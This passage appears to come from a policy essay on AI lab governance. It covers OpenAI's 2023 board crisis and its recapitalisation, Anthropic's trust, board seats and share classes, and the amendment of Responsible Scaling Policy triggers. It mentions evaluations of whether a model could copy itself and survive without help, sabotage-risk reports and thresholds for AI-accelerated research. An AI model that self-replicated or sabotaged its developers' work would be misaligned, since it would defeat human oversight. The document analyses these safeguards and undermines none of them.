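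The board clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but he was back five days later. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, could each withhold something the company needed. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes Altman's return to their pressure campaign.

The staff could withhold their work. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed it.

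Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Much of that was to be cloud computing that Microsoft had not yet supplied, and it could have slowed OpenAI's work considerably by withholding it. Microsoft also offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and its licence to OpenAI's technology would have let them continue much of the same research.

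Investors could refuse to buy employees' shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had been about to lead a purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The buyers had not yet paid and were unlikely to pay that price for a company without Altman.

These threats strengthened one another. The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, and Microsoft's offer meant they could resign without much risk. If the directors had refused to give in, they might have been left governing an organisation with almost no employees. Toner reportedly told executives that allowing OpenAI to collapse could be consistent with its mission. She may have been right about the board's duties, but the staff would have resumed similar work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

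The outcome was a compromise. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### Why the directors acted in secret

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. According to Toner, they kept their plan to remove him secret because he would have done everything he could to stop them. She also said employees had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

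OpenAI's outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. But it also found that they had rushed the decision, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

Both accounts may be right about the secrecy. It probably made the vote possible, but it also left the directors without allies afterwards. They gave the staff almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, and Mira Murati, their interim chief executive, was soon working for his return. A board that may have to dismiss a popular chief executive needs a successor who has agreed to serve and an explanation it can publish on the first day. It also needs to know what its largest supplier will do.

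### What the 2025 recapitalisation changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and took about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special rights to appoint every director and remove them at any time.

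The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before letting the change proceed. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and receive the same information as directors. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

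The conditions give two public officials a basis for intervening if OpenAI abandons the arrangement. In 2023 the directors had no ally with a detailed written agreement to enforce. The separation between the two boards is a much weaker safeguard. At the start, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so nearly everyone with the right to remove the company's directors was one of those directors. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the SSC's chair, did not serve on both boards, but the rest can still outvote two directors who object.

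Under the agreements, employees could also still resign and investors could still withhold money. Employees sold shares that month at a valuation of $500 billion, nearly six times the 2023 figure. They would therefore have more to lose if a board dismissed the chief executive and the share price fell.

### Anthropic's board before its listing

Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a supplement to the company's public benefit status, which lets directors consider the public interest but still has shareholders elect them. In 2023 Anthropic created Class T stock, which lets the trust, its only holder, elect and remove a growing number of directors.

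The trust gained its power slowly. In December 2023 it elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it would gain its full rights on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that sum by November 2024, so the trust could probably have elected a majority in 2025. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

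That majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held each seat on 7 October. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, and had not filled Kreps's seat.

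The chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The table shows the outcome if the trust's appointees had all voted one way and all the other directors had voted the other way. It includes two readings of the certificate's conflict rule, because that rule would matter in a vote on Dario Amodei's own job.

| Proposal by the trust's appointees | Full board | With one trust seat vacant |
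|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Passes 4–3 | Tied 3–3, and the chief executive decides |
| Dismiss the chief executive, who can vote but not break a tie | Passes 4–3 | Tied 3–3, and he stays |
| Dismiss the chief executive, who cannot vote at all | Passes 4–2 | Passes 3–2 |

One resignation could therefore have changed the result of a board vote on most questions from a loss for the chief executive to a win. Directors don't have to vote in blocs, and they owe their duties to the company, not to whoever appointed them. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic's board ever split this way. But the trust is meant to matter in the rare case where the two sides disagree, and it left its deciding seat empty for at least five months.

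According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, changes to the RSP need the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust first. In July, when the trust's appointees held only half of the filled board seats, Anthropic made an ordinary change to its safety rules that narrowed guaranteed staff access to unredacted Risk Reports.

### Vacancies inside the trust

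The trust, which is supposed to have five members, also had vacancies in 2026. Two founding trustees finished their terms in January, and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined (CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*). That left three trustees until July, when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became the fourth (Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The physicist Christopher Stubbs became the fifth on 21 October (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). If the trust decides by simple majority, two trustees could have controlled its decisions from January to July.

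Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic. The short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the work, but also give an outspoken trustee little security. Consultation is useful because candidates have to understand a complicated business, but it also gives the company a chance to steer the trust towards agreeable people. Outsiders can't tell whether the company has ever objected to a candidate.

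The trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. A company spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus for the 2026 share sale. The trust would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. Replacing them takes time, and the chief executive would probably find out before the board voted.

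### Five classes of shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus described five classes of stock, which separate ownership from votes. NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* give the main terms:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with generally no vote on other matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
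| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% on those matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general vote, except where the law requires one |

The founders hold a single Class F share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Four of the seven can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, even if every other shareholder opposes them. The seven also together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. At the offer price of $83 and the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth roughly 9% of the company.

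The founders can now fill the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one of those three directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that the founders' voting power will not shrink if Anthropic issues more shares. An investor therefore can't gradually buy enough stock to outvote them.

Their control would last only while at least three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares, according to an early report, stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*. Once most founders have left and no Class F stock remains, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors each year, which would slow a hostile takeover.

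Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. This is an improvement, because SaferAI had marked Anthropic down in its comparison of safety frameworks for having no board committee dedicated to risk. The trust appointed both members to the board, which gives them some distance from the founders. A reviewer should check whether the committee's charter lets it delay a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, and whether its two members, who have other jobs, have enough staff to use that power.

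The nominating committee, which helps choose directors, looks less independent. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust, which is meant to provide independence, can elect most of its board. Controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an insider, on its committee.

### Does the trust control the fourth seat alone?

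Press accounts of the prospectus differ on how freely the trust can choose the board. NDTV Profit and Financial Express say the trust elects and removes a majority of the board, without mentioning any need for consent. But in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says a committee the founders control can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments.

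The accounts may be compatible, because the trust could have the formal right to elect four directors and still need the committee's agreement on who fills one of those seats. The press accounts don't make clear whether it needs that agreement, but the exact clause in the prospectus would. Calling the trust's majority independent would be premature without checking that clause.

If the trust fills all four seats alone, its appointees can win votes 4–3 when they agree. If it needs the founders' consent for the fourth, the trust and the founders control three seats each, and the last director must be acceptable to both. That director might judge a difficult release very well, but would be less likely to vote to dismiss the chief executive, because the founders could have rejected a candidate who seemed willing to do so.

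The founders could also win if the committee rejected every candidate. The seat would stay empty, the board would be back at 3–3, and the chief executive would decide ties if the old rule survived the listing. The charter could prevent this by letting the trust fill the seat temporarily after, say, 60 days without agreement.

### Who can change the trust

A right to appoint directors gives little control if someone else can cancel it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, describes three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors, with the board. A supermajority of shareholders could also act without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time.

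The lawyers called the last route a failsafe for shareholders. This protection is reasonable, because five outsiders who are paid little or nothing and have no financial stake in a very valuable company can choose most of its board. It also means the trustees keep their power only as long as the shareholders, whose interests they may have to oppose, allow it.

The listing may have changed who can use the failsafe. If the threshold is 75% and the Class F share counts towards it, neither of which is certain, the other shareholders could not amend the trust without the founders, because they have only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the other shareholders' votes. The failsafe, a protection for investors, would then mainly give the founders a veto over attempts to weaken the trust, though they could also join such an attempt.

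Outsiders could not check the details of the trust before the listing. Loops found nothing in the certificate that lets shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the trust can appoint. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as still undisclosed on 22 October.

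The same article said that the trust could block important company decisions. As loops read the certificate, it only requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If that reading is right, the trust could not veto such a transfer, and its directors would have to win a board vote in time to stop it.

### The case for the design, and the doubts

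Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and wanted a more stable arrangement. Over the weekend after Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. Anthropic's directors have duties to shareholders as well as to the public, and the trust chooses directors but doesn't run the company. Both features make a sudden break with investors less likely.

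The founders' voting bloc protects Anthropic from investor pressure to put profit first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the prospectus describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. An activist fund that wanted Anthropic to release a delayed model could not outvote the founders or elect a majority of the board. The founders have also promised 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens their personal reason to put profit first, though the value of the donation still rises with the share price.

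These protections work best when the founders want to resist investors, and are weaker when the founders are the problem. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a Greek version of a Reuters Breakingviews column, accepts that the founders' commitment looks sincere but objects that fallible people still largely decide what is good for humanity. It adds that competition may lead them to do too little to control the technology. Sincere founders could persuade themselves that humanity is safer if Anthropic stays ahead, and the 50.1% vote gives public investors no effective way to disagree.

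In the December 2023 essay "AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance", the law professor Roberto Tallarita doubted that inventive corporate structures could reliably restrain the profit motive. OpenAI had given its directors unusually broad freedom to ignore investors, yet investors and employees prevailed within days. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

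*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the narrower worry that the trust agreement might leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody intended that. Its argument relies heavily on missing information. The trust has since appointed directors, who briefly held a majority on the board, so "powerless" now seems too strong. But the trust has not publicly opposed the founders on anything important, which would be a much better test of its power than an appointment they welcomed.

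A crisis like OpenAI's in 2023 would probably unfold differently at Anthropic. Its investors comparable to Microsoft have few votes, and the proceeds of the listing reduce its immediate need for more funding. But employees could still leave with a dismissed chief executive, and six other founders might go with him. The trust could win the vote and still face the threat of mass resignations, as OpenAI's directors did.

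### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

AI labs have only a few years of experience with independent bodies of this kind. The ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's has had one since the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Most of the board's members choose their own successors. Unilever kept responsibility for finances and operations and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

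Unilever and Ben & Jerry's coexisted for about two decades without a major public lawsuit. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee in 2022 so that sales could continue under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent board sued, arguing that the sale violated its rights under the merger agreement. It also accused Unilever of freezing directors' pay to pressure them. A federal judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled that December.

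Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had suppressed its public statements on Gaza and threatened to dismantle its board. It later alleged that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the social mission. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying Ben & Jerry's had lost the independence the merger agreement promised.

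Unilever spun off its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the new owner of Ben & Jerry's. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving directors ineligible. Magnum said it wanted better governance and that an audit had found weaknesses in the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Mittal rejected its criticisms. Term limits are common and can be sensible, but an owner that introduces one during a dispute can remove its opponents without having to show that they are wrong.

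Ben & Jerry's directors had a contract, not just a mission statement, and could sue the company's owner, Unilever, which may explain why Unilever settled. But Unilever could still sell the business first and argue about its right to do so afterwards. A court can award money for a bad sale of an ice-cream business, but it can do much less after a lab has released a dangerous model's weights, the files that anyone could use to run it. The trust at an AI lab would therefore need the right to stop certain actions before they happen, and enough notice to use it.

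### Questions to ask every year

A lab should start its annual review by counting votes twice, once with every seat full and once with only the people currently in office. If the results differ, the body responsible for the vacancy should fill it by a fixed date or name a temporary director. The review should also check when terms expire. All members of Anthropic's trust serve one-year terms, so a few slow appointments could leave it short of members in the month of an important release.

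The reviewer should ask what information the appointing body gets that management hasn't approved. Trustees who hear about safety only from the chief executive can't judge whether the directors they appoint are challenging him. They could meet the Responsible Scaling Officer and several evaluation staff privately each quarter. The reviewer might also ask each trustee to describe the most serious recent disagreement inside the lab. If none of them can, the trustees may be poorly informed, or the lab may have had unusually little disagreement.

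Independent people also need money that the company can't cut off in a dispute. If a trust has to send management each lawyer's bill, the bills may reveal its concerns, and management can delay payment. A fixed annual budget in a separate account would avoid both problems. A few million dollars, a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model, would pay for a five-member, part-time trust to have its own lawyers and technical advisers.

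Legal standing, the right to bring a case to court, is easy to overlook because it matters only in a dispute. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its duty to balance profit and public purpose if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. A member of the public harmed by the company's model would have no such right. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that the trust agreement can also be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The reviewer should find out whether the trustees could sue on their own and whether a court could hear them within days.

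Finally, the board should list everyone outside the voting rules who could reverse its decision by leaving or withholding something, and estimate how long the lab could operate without them. The list would include the main cloud supplier and the few researchers whom hundreds of others would follow. It should also give the dates of large share sales, because employees will be especially reluctant to accept a crisis in the week before one. Anthropic's investors have less power to reverse decisions this way now that the company has raised so much. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* reports an analysis suggesting that even a weak share price may not change management's priorities.

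Employees can use the same power to protect a safety commitment. If several hundred researchers threatened to leave if the company dismissed its safety officer for delaying a launch, the chief executive would have to take the threat as seriously as OpenAI's directors took the letter of November 2023. A board can't order its staff to do this, but it can make it more likely by telling them in advance what the officer is entitled to stop and why.

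## Setting triggers in advance, and rules for changing them

Employees can defend a safety officer's right to stop a launch only if they know when she should use it. A lab can decide this in advance by setting a trigger, a condition that calls for a specified response. But the lab can usually rewrite the trigger just as the condition is about to be met.

### The parts of a trigger

A hypothetical lab worried about theft of its model weights hires outside testers to attack its systems every quarter. It adopts a rule that if the testers copy any of the weights, the head of security must suspend all large training runs within 24 hours. The runs can restart once a second team has tried the same attack and failed.

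This rule has all the parts a trigger needs. The condition is observable, because anyone who reads the testers' report will agree on whether the testers got the weights. If the condition were "security is inadequate", people would argue about whether it had been met. The response has a deadline, and the next test has a date because a condition that nobody checks can hold for months unnoticed. Suspension is the default, so training stops even if the executives can't agree. One named person decides, and she should have a deputy for when she is away. The condition for resuming makes people more willing to start a pause, because they can see how it would end. It also stops executives from ending a pause merely because they are impatient.

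Some real rules come close. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for investigating security alerts during training has a deadline and a default. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes another rule, which Anthropic announced in November 2026. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The default and end date are clear, but the rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety.

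A lab also has to set the trigger early enough to leave time for the response. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, the lab has to set the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level. Early triggers produce false alarms, though. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The lab would pause 28 times, and 19 of those pauses would be unnecessary. Staff would remember the 19 and ask for a higher threshold. When the lab adopts the trigger, it should publish the rate of false alarms it expects, so that nobody can later present those false alarms as proof that the rule has failed.

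### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining one of its most important conditions, the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. In February 2026 it redefined the upper level as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers, so in April Anthropic specified faster progress. It revised the definition again in July and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

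Under the July text, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain would rise from 9 times to about 81 times.

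Logs can't show the acceleration directly, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without its own models. A small difference in that estimate can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

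Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a system card saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true, because the system card's statement was about one model and the prospectus counted expected progress. Counting expected progress is sensible, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because it did not disclose in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

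Anthropic has suggested in its policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might trigger less demanding safeguards. It already tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which it put at 26% in August. A rule could, for example, require complete logging of AI development work within 60 days of that share reaching 40%. This would be crude, but everyone would know when the rule applied.

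### Why a lab abandons a promise it meant

Suppose a lab would gain G by breaking a promise. With probability p, outsiders detect the breach, and the lab then loses R in fines, customers and staff. It keeps the promise when pR is greater than G. With G = 10, R = 30 and p = 0.5, the expected loss is 15, so the lab keeps the promise.

This explains how a lab can abandon a promise that it made sincerely. When the lab publishes the promise, the dangerous model may be years away and the lab would lose little by delaying, so G might be 2. Executives can honestly expect to keep their word. Once the model exists and a competitor is a month behind, G might be 20. The promise now fails, even if the same people run the company and believe the same things about safety.

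But a lab that wants to escape a promise doesn't have to cheat. It can announce that it is changing the rule, put up with some criticism, and then do what it wanted to do. If an open amendment costs 5, the lab's options with G = 10 look like this:

| Choice | Gain | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break it | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Amend it openly | 10 | 5 | +5 |

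The lab would amend the commitment rather than breach it, so raising the penalty for a breach from 30 to 300 would change nothing. The lab keeps its promise only if G is smaller than both the expected penalty and the cost of an amendment, so the rules for amending a commitment matter as much as the trigger.

A notice period works by shrinking G, the lab's gain from an amendment. If a three-month wait would let a rival take 60% of that gain, the amendment would bring the lab only 4 and lose it 5. That assumption is plausible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

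Real executives don't make these calculations, and many keep promises because they would be ashamed to break them. Shame is an added deterrent, but a weaker one against amending a promise, because people can tell themselves, sometimes correctly, that they are acting on what they have learned. A lab should be able to fix a bad rule easily, so only amendments that weaken a safeguard should be hard to make.

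### The RSP's promise to pause

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to comply with those safeguards. Part of the trigger for the third level was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic expected "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

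In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out counting other companies' language models when it judged whether its own were dangerous, to avoid a race to the bottom. In an extreme emergency, where a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed several of its triggers but kept its general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The autonomy test, which had triggered stricter safeguards, became a checkpoint that triggered more evaluation. Anthropic also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It reasonably explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, but the new requirement leaves more to judgement than test scores did.

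Under a footnote in the same version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The 2023 refusal to count rivals' models had therefore lasted only 13 months and ended well before the rewrite that drew most of the criticism.

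Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of people its third-level security had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. This may be right, but Anthropic activated the third level on 22 May, so it loosened the standard eight days before it had to meet it.

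Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. This gave it an alternative to a full pause, but the standard it had to meet did not depend on anyone else.

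By February 2026 the cautious default was becoming awkward. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised, and two weeks later it replaced the whole system.

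In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following on its own. The change is clearest at the upper threshold for AI research, which Anthropic later declared met. Under the 2025 text, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress had to have, at a minimum, security that would stop state-level attackers from stealing its weights. In version 3.4, security of roughly that strength is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, log its AI development comprehensively, assess alignment and test its safeguards better.

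The two definitions of the threshold differ, and the November determination concerned future models, so the old rule might not have forced a pause that month. But under the old rule, outsiders could have held Anthropic to a fixed standard before it trained such a model. Anthropic now has more freedom to decide how much security is enough.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still provides for pauses in some cases. In an appendix to version 3.4, it sets out three scenarios that depend on its competitors. In these scenarios, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the upper threshold for AI research.

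| Scenario | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
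| Strong evidence shows that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The table omits what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic has no duty to delay. The second scenario is also hard to satisfy, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

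These rules also change what Anthropic must do when it is uncertain. In 2025, it had to assume a model was dangerous if it couldn't tell. Under the appendix, it has to use its best judgement when it can't tell whether a scenario applies, which it expects to happen often. A lab that doesn't know how far ahead it is will probably not conclude that it has to stop.

After version 3.0 came out, readers wondered whether Anthropic could still pause outside the listed cases. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A company can already stop its own work, so the statement adds no duty. Anthropic has used this freedom. It delayed the training of its next model from November 2026 to January, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But Tech Trenches points out that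 outsiders did not see the original date or the standard Anthropic has to meet before it starts.

### Does stopping alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's reason for the rewrite is a collective-action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so no company acting alone can achieve what all of them could together. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

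The argument needs more than the claim that one company can't remove all the risk. Suppose a careful lab adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 4. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 5% to 4%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's share above 5 points, perhaps because the rival gains the careful lab's customers and researchers, or because regulators lose their best source of advice. That could happen, but Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of the size of these effects. They would also be much smaller for a six-week pause than for a two-year one.

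In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic actions that made him doubt the company. Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, includes the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow or stop when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions aggressively. thezvi agreed that these sacrifices were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced the decision in several cases. The reply is good evidence about Anthropic's motives, but people worried about the missing commitment want to know what the company will do when its motives conflict.

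Lifland (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He agrees that one company can't solve the problem, and doubts that one country can. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious. If China refused any deal, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

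Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Lifland disagree largely about whether stopping first would make others more willing to follow or simply let them overtake. Nobody has tried stopping first on the scale Lifland has in mind, and Lifland is writing about national policy more than the conduct of a single firm. His argument still weakens Anthropic's case in one respect, because a pause can be worthwhile for its effect on negotiations even if it does little to reduce risk directly.

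### OpenAI's clause and Google's weapons pledge

Under the competitor clause in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

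On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's current arrangement, because OpenAI's ordinary rule stays in force until a rival does something everyone can see, while Anthropic has to collect evidence about its rivals before its strongest duties begin. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. A third company could also cite OpenAI's lowered safeguards as a reason to lower its own, and the least careful developer would gradually set the standard for the rest.

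OpenAI is rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the clause may not survive. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December. The new version is worth checking for the duty to halt development at the Critical level, since OpenAI has now built a model that reached that level. Anthropic's version 3.4 also appears to have been current then, though UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

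Google made a much simpler promise in June 2018, when it published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Thousands of its employees had protested that year against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

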